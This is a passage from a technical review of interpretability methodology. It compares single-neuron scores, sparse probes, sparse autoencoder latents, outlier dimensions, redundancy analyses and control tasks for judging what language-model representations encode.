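| Best single unit | 0.80 | about 49,000 |
| Vote of many units | 0.98 | about 4,600 |
| Trained probe on all units | 0.9997 | about 75 |

The best single units do carry information. Their score of 0.80 is the highest of 2,560, so it should be compared with the best unit's score for a random set of 50 tokens, which exceeded 0.64 only about one time in a hundred. But the vote, which accounts for most of the performance, is a direction rather than a reading of single units, because it sums the units' signs with weights of +1 or −1. In a subset of 15 categories, an average of 65 units per category reached the threshold. A direction with 65 equal weights is nearly perpendicular to each of the corresponding axes, at an angle of about 83 degrees.

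A vote can also work in coordinates that are arbitrary by construction. In the example with 1,000 rotated units, no single unit has an R² much above 0.01, but adding up all the units, each weighted +1 if it rises with the target and −1 if it falls, gives an R² of about 0.64.

Nalagatla describes the trained probe's weights as axis-aligned because 99.9% of them have the same sign as the unit's individual correlation with the category. This would happen in any basis whose units are nearly uncorrelated, since the probe's weights are then almost proportional to the individual correlations. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, but that comparison only tests for nonlinear codes, because the linear probe can already use any direction. The reported controls include random token sets and untrained models, but a random rotation of the trained model's activations would be more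 relevant. Without it, the results can't show that the standard coordinates are better than others.

The claim that rotation adds almost nothing rests on an AUC difference of 0.018. That difference is large near the top of the scale, because the remaining error (1 − AUC) falls about sixtyfold, from 0.0186 for the vote to 0.0003 for the probe. The vote ranks 4,600 other tokens above a typical animal, which limits its use as a detector for 50 animal words. The sixtyfold figure is probably too high, though. In a separate test on held-out tokens, the probe's AUC was between 0.9964 and 0.9992, depending on the amount of training data, so the vote's error was 5 to 23 times the probe's. The vote also had an advantage, because its score includes the tokens Nalagatla used to select its units.

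An intervention in the same paper also suggests that the representation is distributed. Reversing the signs of a category's units in one of the last layers made the model much less likely to produce words from that category. Reversing a different category's units had little effect once Nalagatla excluded the units the two categories shared. Reversing a single unit had no effect, and the effect appeared only after some 200 to 500 units were reversed.

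Nalagatla also applied the procedure to MLP activations, where the best units scored 0.82, compared with 0.80 in the residual stream of the same model. The gap was similarly small in three other models. This model has 9,216 MLP units per layer, so the search had more than three times as many chances to find a high score as in the residual stream. On this measure, the privileged MLP basis has no clear advantage, unlike in the agreement circuits. The two results are compatible because a category can be readable from many units that the model barely uses for a given output.

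### Outlier coordinates

A few residual-stream units have much larger activations than the rest. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, count a unit as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. The largest outlier variance was 3,512 in their GPT-2 model and 4.9 in BERT.

They fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, and then tried to do each task with a threshold on the highest-variance unit alone. In GPT-2, this unit averaged 79.7%, against 81.9% for the full model. In BERT it averaged 69.4% against 83.6%, and in RoBERTa 71.2% against 88.2%. Another unit sometimes did better. On one task in BERT, the unit with the fifth-highest variance came within 1% of the full model, while the highest-variance unit fell short by more than a fifth.

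Across all units, accuracy correlated strongly with variance. Part of this correlation may come from the threshold search, which moved in steps of 0.5. That step is fine-grained for a unit with a standard deviation of 60 but very coarse for one with a standard deviation of 0.3. Fine-tuning also trains a model to make the task's label easy to read from its final representation, so high single-unit scores after fine-tuning are weak evidence about how the original model arranged the same information.

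R² and AUC do not depend on a unit's scale, so they do not automatically favour outliers, but measures that do depend on scale can be badly misleading. Suppose one unit has a standard deviation of 60 and its means for two classes differ by 3, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and its means differ by 2. A ranking by the difference in means, such as Probeless, puts the outlier first. If the activations are normally distributed, the outlier's AUC is 0.51 and the other unit's is 0.92. A ridge probe on unscaled activations also favours outliers, because a unit with large activations needs only a small weight and so incurs a small penalty.

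Outliers also change how a rotation affects unit scores. Suppose a layer has 768 independent units, one with a variance of 3,512 that predicts the target perfectly and 767 with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to it. After a random rotation, the outlier accounts for most of the variance in most of the new units, and about half of them have an R² above 0.67. If all the units had equal variance, the average score after rotation would be 0.0013. Many high unit scores can therefore come from a single high-variance direction that isn't aligned with an axis. The variance-weighted average of the unit scores, the encoding score from the previous section, is 0.82 both before and after the rotation, because a rotation only redistributes the explained variance among the units.

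Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the most extreme outliers, known as massive activations, to a particular feed-forward block in each model. The block produces them when one fixed coordinate of its input is large enough (or small enough, in some models). They also seem hard to prevent by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a test of whether they arise only because the residual stream has to serve too many purposes. The models had a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the outlier formed again inside it, in a fixed coordinate and on the start token. Pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier stronger. This suggests that the outliers have a function, which doesn't conflict with the evidence on Adam. A model may need a very large activation somewhere,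 and the optimizer may determine whether it lines up with a coordinate.

Outliers on the start token can mislead researchers who average activations over all the tokens in a text. If a unit has an activation of 1,000 on the start token and about 0 elsewhere, its average over n tokens is about 1,000/n. This average reflects the length of the text, so the unit will appear to predict anything that correlates with length, such as genre or date. Leaving the start token out of the average solves the problem.

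### Learned coordinates from sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that don't match any axis, researchers can try to learn better coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction has a number called a latent, which is zero for most inputs. If the method works as intended, each latent corresponds to one feature, and a one-unit probe on a latent scores that feature directly.

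The invariance result doesn't apply to SAEs. A dictionary has many more latents than the layer has units, the encoder is nonlinear, and the reconstruction is imperfect, so a joint probe on the latents can do better or worse than one on the original activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They added probes on up to 128 latents to a set of standard methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset. An SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the set slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also brought no overall gain when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often generalised worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

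Single latents sometimes scored very well, but some of these scores were misleading. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, where the latent was inactive. The latent represents the English phrase rather than the concept, and the original test could not distinguish the two. Another latent separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82 because it responded to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often.

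Results were more favourable for sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text had an AUC of only 0.76, but many of its apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. On sentences where a majority of three language models disagreed with the label, the single latent matched the majority better than either a 128-latent probe or logistic regression on the original activations, because a probe with only one predictor is less able to fit labelling mistakes.

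A latent's high score also doesn't prove that the SAE found one of the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compares normal SAEs with SAEs trained with some parts frozen at random values. In one comparison on Gemma-2-2B, the best single latent classified texts with 70% accuracy in a normal SAE, 70% with random decoder directions, and 65% with random encoder directions. The random encoder is the stricter control for unit scores, because the encoder determines which inputs activate a latent.

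Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of 73,728 latents will match a category by chance. These latents also predict the category on new texts, so held-out data won't rule them out as it would units that score well only by luck in a small sample. But size can't be the whole explanation. If activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions of this layer, the best of 73,728 random directions would have an R² below 0.01 with a given category, which is enough for about 54% accuracy. Random latents probably do better because real activations vary mostly along a few directions, and broad categories such as language or topic differ along those same directions.

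In Nalagatla's paper, the best single SAE latent for each category on Gemma 3-4B had a mean AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.95 for a sign vote over about 200 units. This makes the SAE look much worse than it should, because it compares one latent with many units. The best single residual-stream unit in that layer averaged 0.76, lower than the best latent. Even the one-to-one comparison is rough, because the best latent was chosen from about 16,000 and the SAE was trained on running text, not isolated tokens.

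With artificial data, researchers can check recovered features against the true ones. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, defining each feature as a direction, and none of the SAE designs they tested recovered the features perfectly. In the synthetic tests of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a linear probe kept an AUC of about 0.93 on unfamiliar combinations of features, but its match with the true features fell to 0.07 out of a possible 1. A high score for predicting a label is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found the feature behind it.

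Unit scores and attribution still differ in learned coordinates. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares their predictions of how the output changes when a single latent is set to zero, using four language models. Gradient-based attribution predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes did so in 17% to 35%. Much of this gap arises because the probes read only the final token and predict no change if the latent is inactive there, even when it affects the output through earlier tokens.

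## What adding units one at a time reveals

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that can use at most k units. Plotting the held-out scores of these probes against k shows how quickly the score climbs from the best single unit's score to the whole layer's.

The curve of R² against the number of units, k, differs across three arrangements from the comparison of single and joint scores, although the best unit has an R² of 0.1 in each. With 100 noisy copies of one signal, the best k units reach an R² of k/(k + 9), which is 0.53 for ten units and 0.92 for all 100. With ten independent parts that add up to the signal, R² rises by 0.1 per unit and reaches 1 at k = 10. With a signal-plus-noise unit and its suppressor, R² jumps from 0.1 to 1 at k = 2. Curves from real models are harder to interpret because a layer can mix these arrangements and every point depends on how the researcher picked the k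 units.

### Picking the units

A layer of 4,096 units contains about 8.4 million pairs and 2 × 10²⁴ sets of eight, so researchers can't test every set. The simplest shortcut is to rank the units individually, by unit score or by the difference in mean activation between the two classes, and take the top k. This is fast but ignores correlations between units. It can fill all k places with near copies of one unit, and it never picks a suppressor.

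Greedy selection adds the most helpful unit at each step, as the Gaussian method does. It accounts for correlations but can't undo an early choice. Suppose a layer contains the suppressor pair and another unit with independent noise and an R² of 0.3. Greedy selection starts with that other unit and reaches an R² of only 0.35 at k = 2, although the suppressor pair would have reached 1.

Researchers can also start with all the units and remove some at each step. They fit a penalised probe, keep the k units with the largest weights, refit, and repeat with a smaller k. Gurnee and colleagues call this adaptive thresholding. For small k, they also used an exact cutting-plane algorithm, which raises a lower bound on the loss of every possible set of k units until the bound meets the loss of the best set found so far.

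The study compared several ways of choosing k MLP neurons, for k from 1 to 8. The table gives held-out F1 scores from the best layer, averaged over all the models and features tested.

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights in a lasso probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
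| Exact optimisation | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

The large probe's weights were the worst of the three guides for choosing a single neuron but the best for choosing a set of eight, presumably because a weight reflects what a neuron adds to the others. The differences are small, but they don't show that correlations can be ignored. Gurnee and colleagues first discarded all but the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest difference in means, and all but 50 for the exact method. This step would have removed any pure suppressor, which has no difference in means, so the comparison can't show how much cancellation matters. The random neurons apparently came from the same shortlist, which would make their scores higher than those of neurons drawn from the whole layer.

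Searching for a set of k units increases the selection bias described earlier, so the search should be repeated within each training fold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses probes on 1, 20 or 100 SAE latents, selects the latents again in every fold, and compares the results against the same number of randomly chosen latents.

### More than 100 features in seven models

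The 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues was the first large survey with k-sparse probes. It covered seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest has 12,288 MLP neurons in total and the largest has 524,288. The study used ten collections of labeled data to test more than 100 yes-or-no features, including the language of a parliamentary speech, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, capital letters, and the occupation of a named person. For each feature and model, Gurnee and colleagues reduced k from 256 to 1 and reported the best layer at each value of k.

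On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given score. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed with scale. Some simple properties of the text, such as capitalisation, seemed to be most concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing causes. Larger models learn more rare features, so a fact such as a person's occupation may get its own neuron only in a large enough model. But a larger model can also split a coarse feature into narrower ones. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. The score for "all capitals" at k = 1 then falls, even though the larger model represents more about capital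 letters.

The comparison also favors larger models, because a search through 40 times as many neurons is more likely to find one that happens to respond to roughly the right inputs. As with large SAE dictionaries, testing on held-out texts doesn't remove this advantage.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the exercise on recent models, using the 113 classification datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Neurons in these models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so they treated each sign as a separate unit and ranked the units by difference in means. The table shows the mean AUC.

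| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.909 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 |

Scores rise with model size in each family by nearly the same amount at k = 1 and k = 16, and the gap between the two is 0.04 to 0.05 in every model. These labels are therefore easier to read from larger models at every k, but there is little sign that larger models concentrate the information in fewer neurons. All the scores are somewhat too high, because Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best layer for each dataset by its test score. In another summary in the same paper, the k = 1 averages are 0.01 to 0.03 lower.

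In one of Gurnee and colleagues' negative results, the curve rose very slowly. They expected to find a "falsehood" neuron using true and false factual statements. Sparse probes did poorly, and the score kept improving until about k = 1,024, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe picked up a general pattern of confusion at unexpected words, and they don't conclude that the model has a widely distributed representation of falsehood. A slow curve can therefore mean that the probe is adding up many weak correlates of a label that doesn't match anything the model represents.

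The French neuron is at the other extreme. Gurnee and colleagues found it by averaging activations over passages from the European Parliament. They set it to zero on every token and measured how much worse the model predicted French text. The average loss rose by 8% in the smallest model, but removing one such neuron from the largest raised it by only 0.2%. Other neurons in the large model may carry the same information, or each neuron may contribute a smaller share of the prediction, and the high score at k = 1 is compatible with both explanations.

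### Superposition, union or composition?

A feature that scores poorly at k = 1 and well at a larger k may be stored in superposition, across several polysemantic units. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the curve looks the same if the feature is a union of narrower features, or a composition of several features that must all be present.

If "athlete" is the union of five equally common sports, each with its own perfect neuron, a single neuron identifies a fifth of the athletes with no false alarms, so its F1 is 0.33. The five neurons together have an F1 of 1. "Living female soccer player" is instead a composition of three attributes. Suppose each attribute also has a perfect neuron and is true of half the people in the dataset, independently of the others. The "female" neuron is then active for every positive example, but only a quarter of the women are living soccer players, so its F1 is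 0.4. The sum of the three neurons separates the positives from the negatives perfectly.

Superposition can produce the same jump. Suppose three polysemantic neurons each activate at 2 on "social security" and at up to 5 on several unrelated phrases, none of which activates more than one of the three. No single neuron can detect "social security" reliably, because unrelated phrases activate it more strongly. But the three activations sum to 6 on "social security" and to at most 5 on anything else.

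This is roughly how the three real "social security" neurons work together. The scheme suits phrases because a token can complete only one two-word phrase at a time, so the model never has to represent two at the same position. The shape of the curve also depends on the examples the researcher chose. Gurnee and colleagues used a narrow dataset. For each of 21 phrases, it had 2,000 passages ending in the phrase and 8,000 ending in one of its words paired with something else. Many single neurons were already nearly perfect on this data.

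Precision and recall help identify a union. A neuron for one sport has high precision and low recall for "athlete", while the single neurons in the other two cases have high recall and low precision. All of Gurnee and colleagues' phrase neurons had higher recall than precision.

A more direct test is to check whether the chosen neurons are active on the same positive examples. If only one sport neuron is active for each athlete, "athlete" is a union of the individual sports. But the test can't distinguish composition from superposition, because in both cases all the neurons are active together whenever the feature is present.

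To distinguish composition from superposition, a researcher has to look at what else activates each neuron. A "female" neuron also responds to other women, while the "social security" neurons respond to unrelated phrases. This takes a large and varied body of text, and a judgement about what counts as related. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron for knives, forks and spoons "faceted", and one for dice and poetry polysemantic, but admit the distinction is currently subjective. They also think models almost certainly combine superposition and composition across several layers, which probes on one layer can't detect.

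Proving that a feature is a sum of polysemantic neurons doesn't establish superposition, because a layer with room for every feature could still represent them in directions that don't align with its neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also argue that text contains far more names and phrases worth recognising than a model has neurons, and that individual neurons are meaningful coordinates. As evidence for the second claim, they report that in early layers of a model with a billion parameters, the 50 best neurons for each phrase had higher F1 scores than the 50 best random combinations of neurons. They add that this was an easy test, because it used only the phrase and its two words in other pairings.

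The weights provide some independent evidence of superposition. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, MLP neurons tend to have both large input weights and strongly negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive until its input is strong, which would filter out weak interference from overlapping features. Gurnee and colleagues had predicted this pattern from a small mathematical model of superposition, though they acknowledge that it could have another cause.

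### Single neurons that score too well

A high score at k = 1 can also be misleading. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on titles. Most of the rest were on section headings, which Gurnee and colleagues' random sample of other tokens rarely included.

Suppose paper titles make up 0.4% of all tokens and section headings 0.5%, and a neuron is active on all of these tokens and no others. A dataset with 1,000 title tokens and 3,000 random other tokens contains only about 15 from section headings, so the neuron's F1 for titles is 0.99. In the full text, only 44% of its activations are on titles, and its F1 is 0.62. A larger random sample with the same balance of classes would not reveal the problem, because section headings would be just as rare in it. The researcher has to think of headings and include them deliberately,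 or look at the raw counts of what activates the neuron.

Precision and recall sometimes indicate what the mismatch is. In the largest Pythia model, a neuron with high recall but low precision for passive verbs also responded to neighbouring prepositions. Another, with high precision but low recall for verbs in general, responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. Both response patterns are quite systematic, but neither matches a standard grammatical category.

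Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same problem on a larger scale in current models. They built a dataset for each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, with equal numbers of examples and non-examples. Each non-example contained only one of the two words. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the chosen neuron had a mean AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and eight neurons together had at least 0.98. Single neurons in Qwen 3 4B averaged about 0.95. For each phrase, Shabalin and Piotrowski then searched a large web corpus for the passage that most activated the best single neuron. That passage contained the phrase for 0.0% of phrases in Gemma and 0.6% in Qwen.

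A neuron may still respond to a phrase that is missing from its top passage, the one that activates it most. But the "social security" neurons respond more strongly to some unrelated inputs than to their phrase, so their scores alone don't justify calling them phrase detectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same check on transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with a larger set of features. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had similar AUCs, but the top passage contained the phrase for 2.6% of the chosen features in one and 21.7% in the other. AUC on this kind of dataset is therefore almost useless for judging whether a unit is specific to the phrase.

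### What a small set leaves out

Ten units can predict a property as well as the whole layer does, even if many other units carry the same information. For example, researchers had used a sparse probe to select 22 "hallucination neurons" in Gemma 3 4B. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that 19 of them have correlations above 0.7 with other units.

A researcher can see what the small set leaves out by comparing its score with the scores of a random set of the same size and a new probe trained on the remaining units. The table shows the expected scores for a layer of 1,000 units with unlimited data. Units not involved in an arrangement carry no information, and the scores for random sets are averages over many draws.

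| Arrangement | Best unit | Best 10 | Random 10 | Refit without the best 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dedicated unit | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ten independent parts | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Signal plus noise, and its suppressor | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1,000 noisy copies | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

When units carry copies of the signal, random units do as well as chosen ones, and removing the chosen units has almost no effect. In the other three arrangements, random sets fail and removing the chosen units destroys the signal. Neither comparison distinguishes those three, so the early part of the curve is still needed.

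In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) looked for small sets of units that were sufficient for a task in BERT and XLNet, a model of similar size. They pooled the residual-stream units from all levels of each model, 9,984 per model. The smallest set that kept 97% of the full accuracy ranged from 10 units, for recognising duplicate questions, to 750, for dividing sentences into phrases. They therefore describe at least 92% of the units as redundant for any one task. However, their definition of "redundant" includes irrelevant units, and they extracted only one minimal set per task, so the remaining units could hold many copies of the relevant information or none. The sets were smallest for sentence-level tasks, for which the models had been fine-tuned, and fine-tuning can itself concentrate information about a label in a few units.

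In another analysis, Dalvi and colleagues chose units without using labels. They grouped units with correlated activations and kept one at random from each group. They could discard 85% of the units in BERT and 92% in XLNet without losing accuracy. This is better evidence of redundancy, but the grouping was loose, since correlations of about 0.3 were enough to put units together. With a stricter threshold, about 95% of the groups contained only units from the same or neighbouring layers. The residual stream carries values from one layer to the next, so some of these correlated units are probably the same coordinate counted twice.

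The number of units a task needs also varies between models. The 2021 survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* mentions a comparison in which two units of fastText, a set of static word vectors, captured a grammatical property as well as up to 35 units of BERT did.

### Random subsets

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) measured what share of the units in a layer of an image classifier they could discard at random while keeping, say, 90% of the full probe's accuracy. For ResNet50, which has 2,048 units in the layer they probed, the share was 90% on a task with ten kinds of object but only 20% on a task with 102 kinds of flower. How redundant a layer is therefore depends on what the probe is predicting. Different random subsets of the same size gave very similar accuracies, so the information was not confined to a particular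 group of units.

Randomly chosen units can predict well even if none is a copy of another. Suppose the activations of 1,000 units vary along only ten directions, and every direction involves every unit. Almost any ten units then determine all the others, so a random ten predict as well as the whole layer. Nanda and colleagues found evidence for something like this. Once k was large enough, k random units did about as well as the first k principal components, the k directions along which the activations vary most.

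A signal can also be spread over every unit without being redundant, as in the earlier example of 1,000 rotated units. A random set of k of those units has an average R² of k/1,000, so half the layer recovers only half the variance on average. Random subsets therefore help distinguish a redundant representation from one that is merely spread out, which unit scores alone can't do.

Results for language models mostly favour redundancy. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, for example, identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy from random BERT units at k = 100. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) compares the top 20% of units with a random 20% and the bottom 20%. The top units usually did much better, but random ones also did well on some complex tasks, such as predicting detailed grammatical categories. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*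 (2022) uses a neural network to estimate how much syntactic information a 768-unit vector carries, and finds that the first or second half alone carries nearly as much as the whole.

*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) reports a much larger test, on MLP neurons. Its probes use each neuron's empirical gradient, which measures how the model's output changes with that neuron's activation, rather than the activation itself. The study ranked all 352,256 MLP neurons of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model by how well they indicate a language skill, divided the ranking into 5,504 sets of 64, and fitted a separate probe to each set. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest sets beat the random baseline. Because no set contains neurons from the sets above it, each lower set also tests how well the skill can be predicted with the higher-ranked neurons removed. The results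 show that many neurons outside the top 64 have gradients that indicate the skill. They don't show whether the lower sets carry the same signal or different cues to the same label, or whether the activations are equally redundant.

More recent studies have examined text embeddings, the single vectors that some models produce to summarise a whole text. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six embedding models on 26 tasks. Discarding up to half the coordinates at random reduced performance on search and classification by less than 10%.

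*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports more extreme results. Two embedding models that take instructions lost very little classification performance when reduced to eight coordinates, 0.2% of the total. E5-large, an older model, lost about 13 points even when it kept 128 coordinates, an eighth of its total. Search and similarity tasks needed more coordinates than classification in all cases, so redundancy again depended on the task.

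Developers can deliberately train a model to produce this pattern. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) notes that some recent models, including Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding, use Matryoshka learning, which trains the first coordinates of a vector to be useful without the rest. If a short prefix of such a model's embedding works well, that is not evidence about how models arrange information by default. Embeddings are also final outputs, and the units inside a language model may be less redundant.

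### Refitting after removal

Gurnee and colleagues recommend iterative pruning for sparse probes, to find the neurons that a minimal set leaves out. The researcher removes the chosen neurons, fits a new probe to the rest, and repeats until the score drops sharply. The number of rounds is a rough measure of how many separate sets of neurons could each support a successful probe.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, applied the same idea to directions in the residual stream instead of single units. The models were small, mostly with four layers of 128 units, and were trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Jiang deleted the direction a probe used, then fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On a task that involved tracking how deeply brackets were nested, a new probe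 still had 31% to 45% accuracy after Jiang deleted 100 of the 128 directions, compared with 9% for guessing.

Jiang explains the recovery with a layer of two units that both equal the label y. A probe that uses only the first unit fails when the researcher deletes that unit, but a new probe can predict y from the second unit without any loss. A researcher who did not refit the probe would conclude that the information was gone.

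The number of deletions can also exaggerate how widely a model spreads a property. In the two-unit example, all the information lies along the single direction (1, 1), so deleting that direction removes it in one step. It takes two deletions only if each probe uses just one of the two units. More generally, the linear edit that Belrose and colleagues derived needs to remove only one direction to eliminate a yes-or-no label's covariance with every unit. Probes often point in other directions because their weights also compensate for noise, so each deletion leaves part of the signal behind. Removing whole units avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the coordinates the researcher used to define the units.

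## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe on a whole layer can have enough weights to memorise which words go with which labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this ability by training the same probe on meaningless labels.

### Random labels for word types

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task works as follows:

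1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, using the frequencies of the real tags.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the random tags and score it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Each word keeps its random tag in the held-out sentences, so a probe can predict the tag there, but only if it recognises the word and has memorised its tag. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018 with 1,024 units per layer.

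| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the small gain on real tags may come from the probe's extra capacity. Even the linear probe, with about 46,000 weights, learned most of the random tags. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes, did not consistently improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did.

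### What one unit can memorise

A one-unit probe for a yes-or-no label has only a slope and an intercept, so it can barely fit random labels. Suppose that 30% of words are nouns and a probe on one unit identifies them with 85% accuracy. On random noun labels, the same probe will do little better than always answering "no", which is right 70% of the time. Its selectivity is therefore about 15 points, roughly its accuracy above that baseline. For a unit chosen in advance, a control task adds almost no information beyond a comparison with the baseline.

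Searching through thousands of units restores the capacity to memorise. Suppose a text uses 500 equally common words, and a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated MLP activations that depend only on the current word. If the words are given random labels, the best unit will typically have an R² of about 0.029 and the best ten together about 0.2, as in the earlier example with 500 texts. But here the best unit's score persists on held-out sentences, because the same words recur with the same random labels. The problem is worse in real text, where a few very common words make up much of the text and chance matches on them count heavily.

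A fair control therefore repeats the whole search, including the choice of layer and of the best k units, for many random assignments of labels to words. This resembles the permutation test for the best unit, except that all occurrences of a word keep the same label. If the training and test sets share no words, no probe can learn to predict the control labels in the test set, and the control score falls to chance.

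For a continuous target such as the year of publication, the researcher can give each author a random year from the real dates and apply it to all of that author's books. The control score is the held-out R² that the full search reaches on these years. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a simpler version, which permutes the targets ten times and reports

error reduction = 1 − (error on real targets) / (error on permuted targets)

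With squared error and a single unit, the error reduction relative to permuted targets is close to the out-of-sample R², because a one-unit probe trained on permuted targets does about as badly as predicting the mean. For a whole layer, the error reduction can be much higher than R². In the earlier example with 100 units and 150 texts, the joint probe had an expected R² of −0.54, so its error was 1.54 times that of predicting the mean. On permuted targets, the same formula gives an error 3.08 times that of predicting the mean. The error reduction is therefore 1 − 1.54/3.08 = 0.50, which matches the R² the layer would reach with unlimited data, even though the fitted probe is worse than predicting the mean.

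### Is memorisation a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. They argue that the aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. The information R carries about T is H(T) − H(T|R). A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't be lower than H(T|R), so every probe gives a lower bound on this information. The probe with the lowest expected loss gives the tightest bound, however large the probe is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation containing the answer.

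They also object to the control task itself. Memorising words is part of knowing a language, so selectivity penalises something useful. Random tags also remove the ambiguity of words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, so a lookup table is the best possible solution.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, because BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors. They therefore compare each representation with a "control function" of it, such as a fixed vector for each word that ignores context. For parts of speech, their estimates for BERT exceeded those for fastText word vectors in only five of eleven languages.

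Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They write a probe's loss as

H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. The loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well. They also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent when the randomisation is perfect. But across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They call this high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated about as weakly. The two criteria would still rank many probes very differently.

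The equivalence argument assumes that control labels are independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which can usually be identified from the representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that a linear probe learned random tags with 49% accuracy from GPT-2 but only 36% from a copy with random weights. Control accuracy therefore also measures how easily a word can be identified from its representation. This makes selectivity safer for comparing probes on one layer than for comparing layers. In ELMo, for example, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer.

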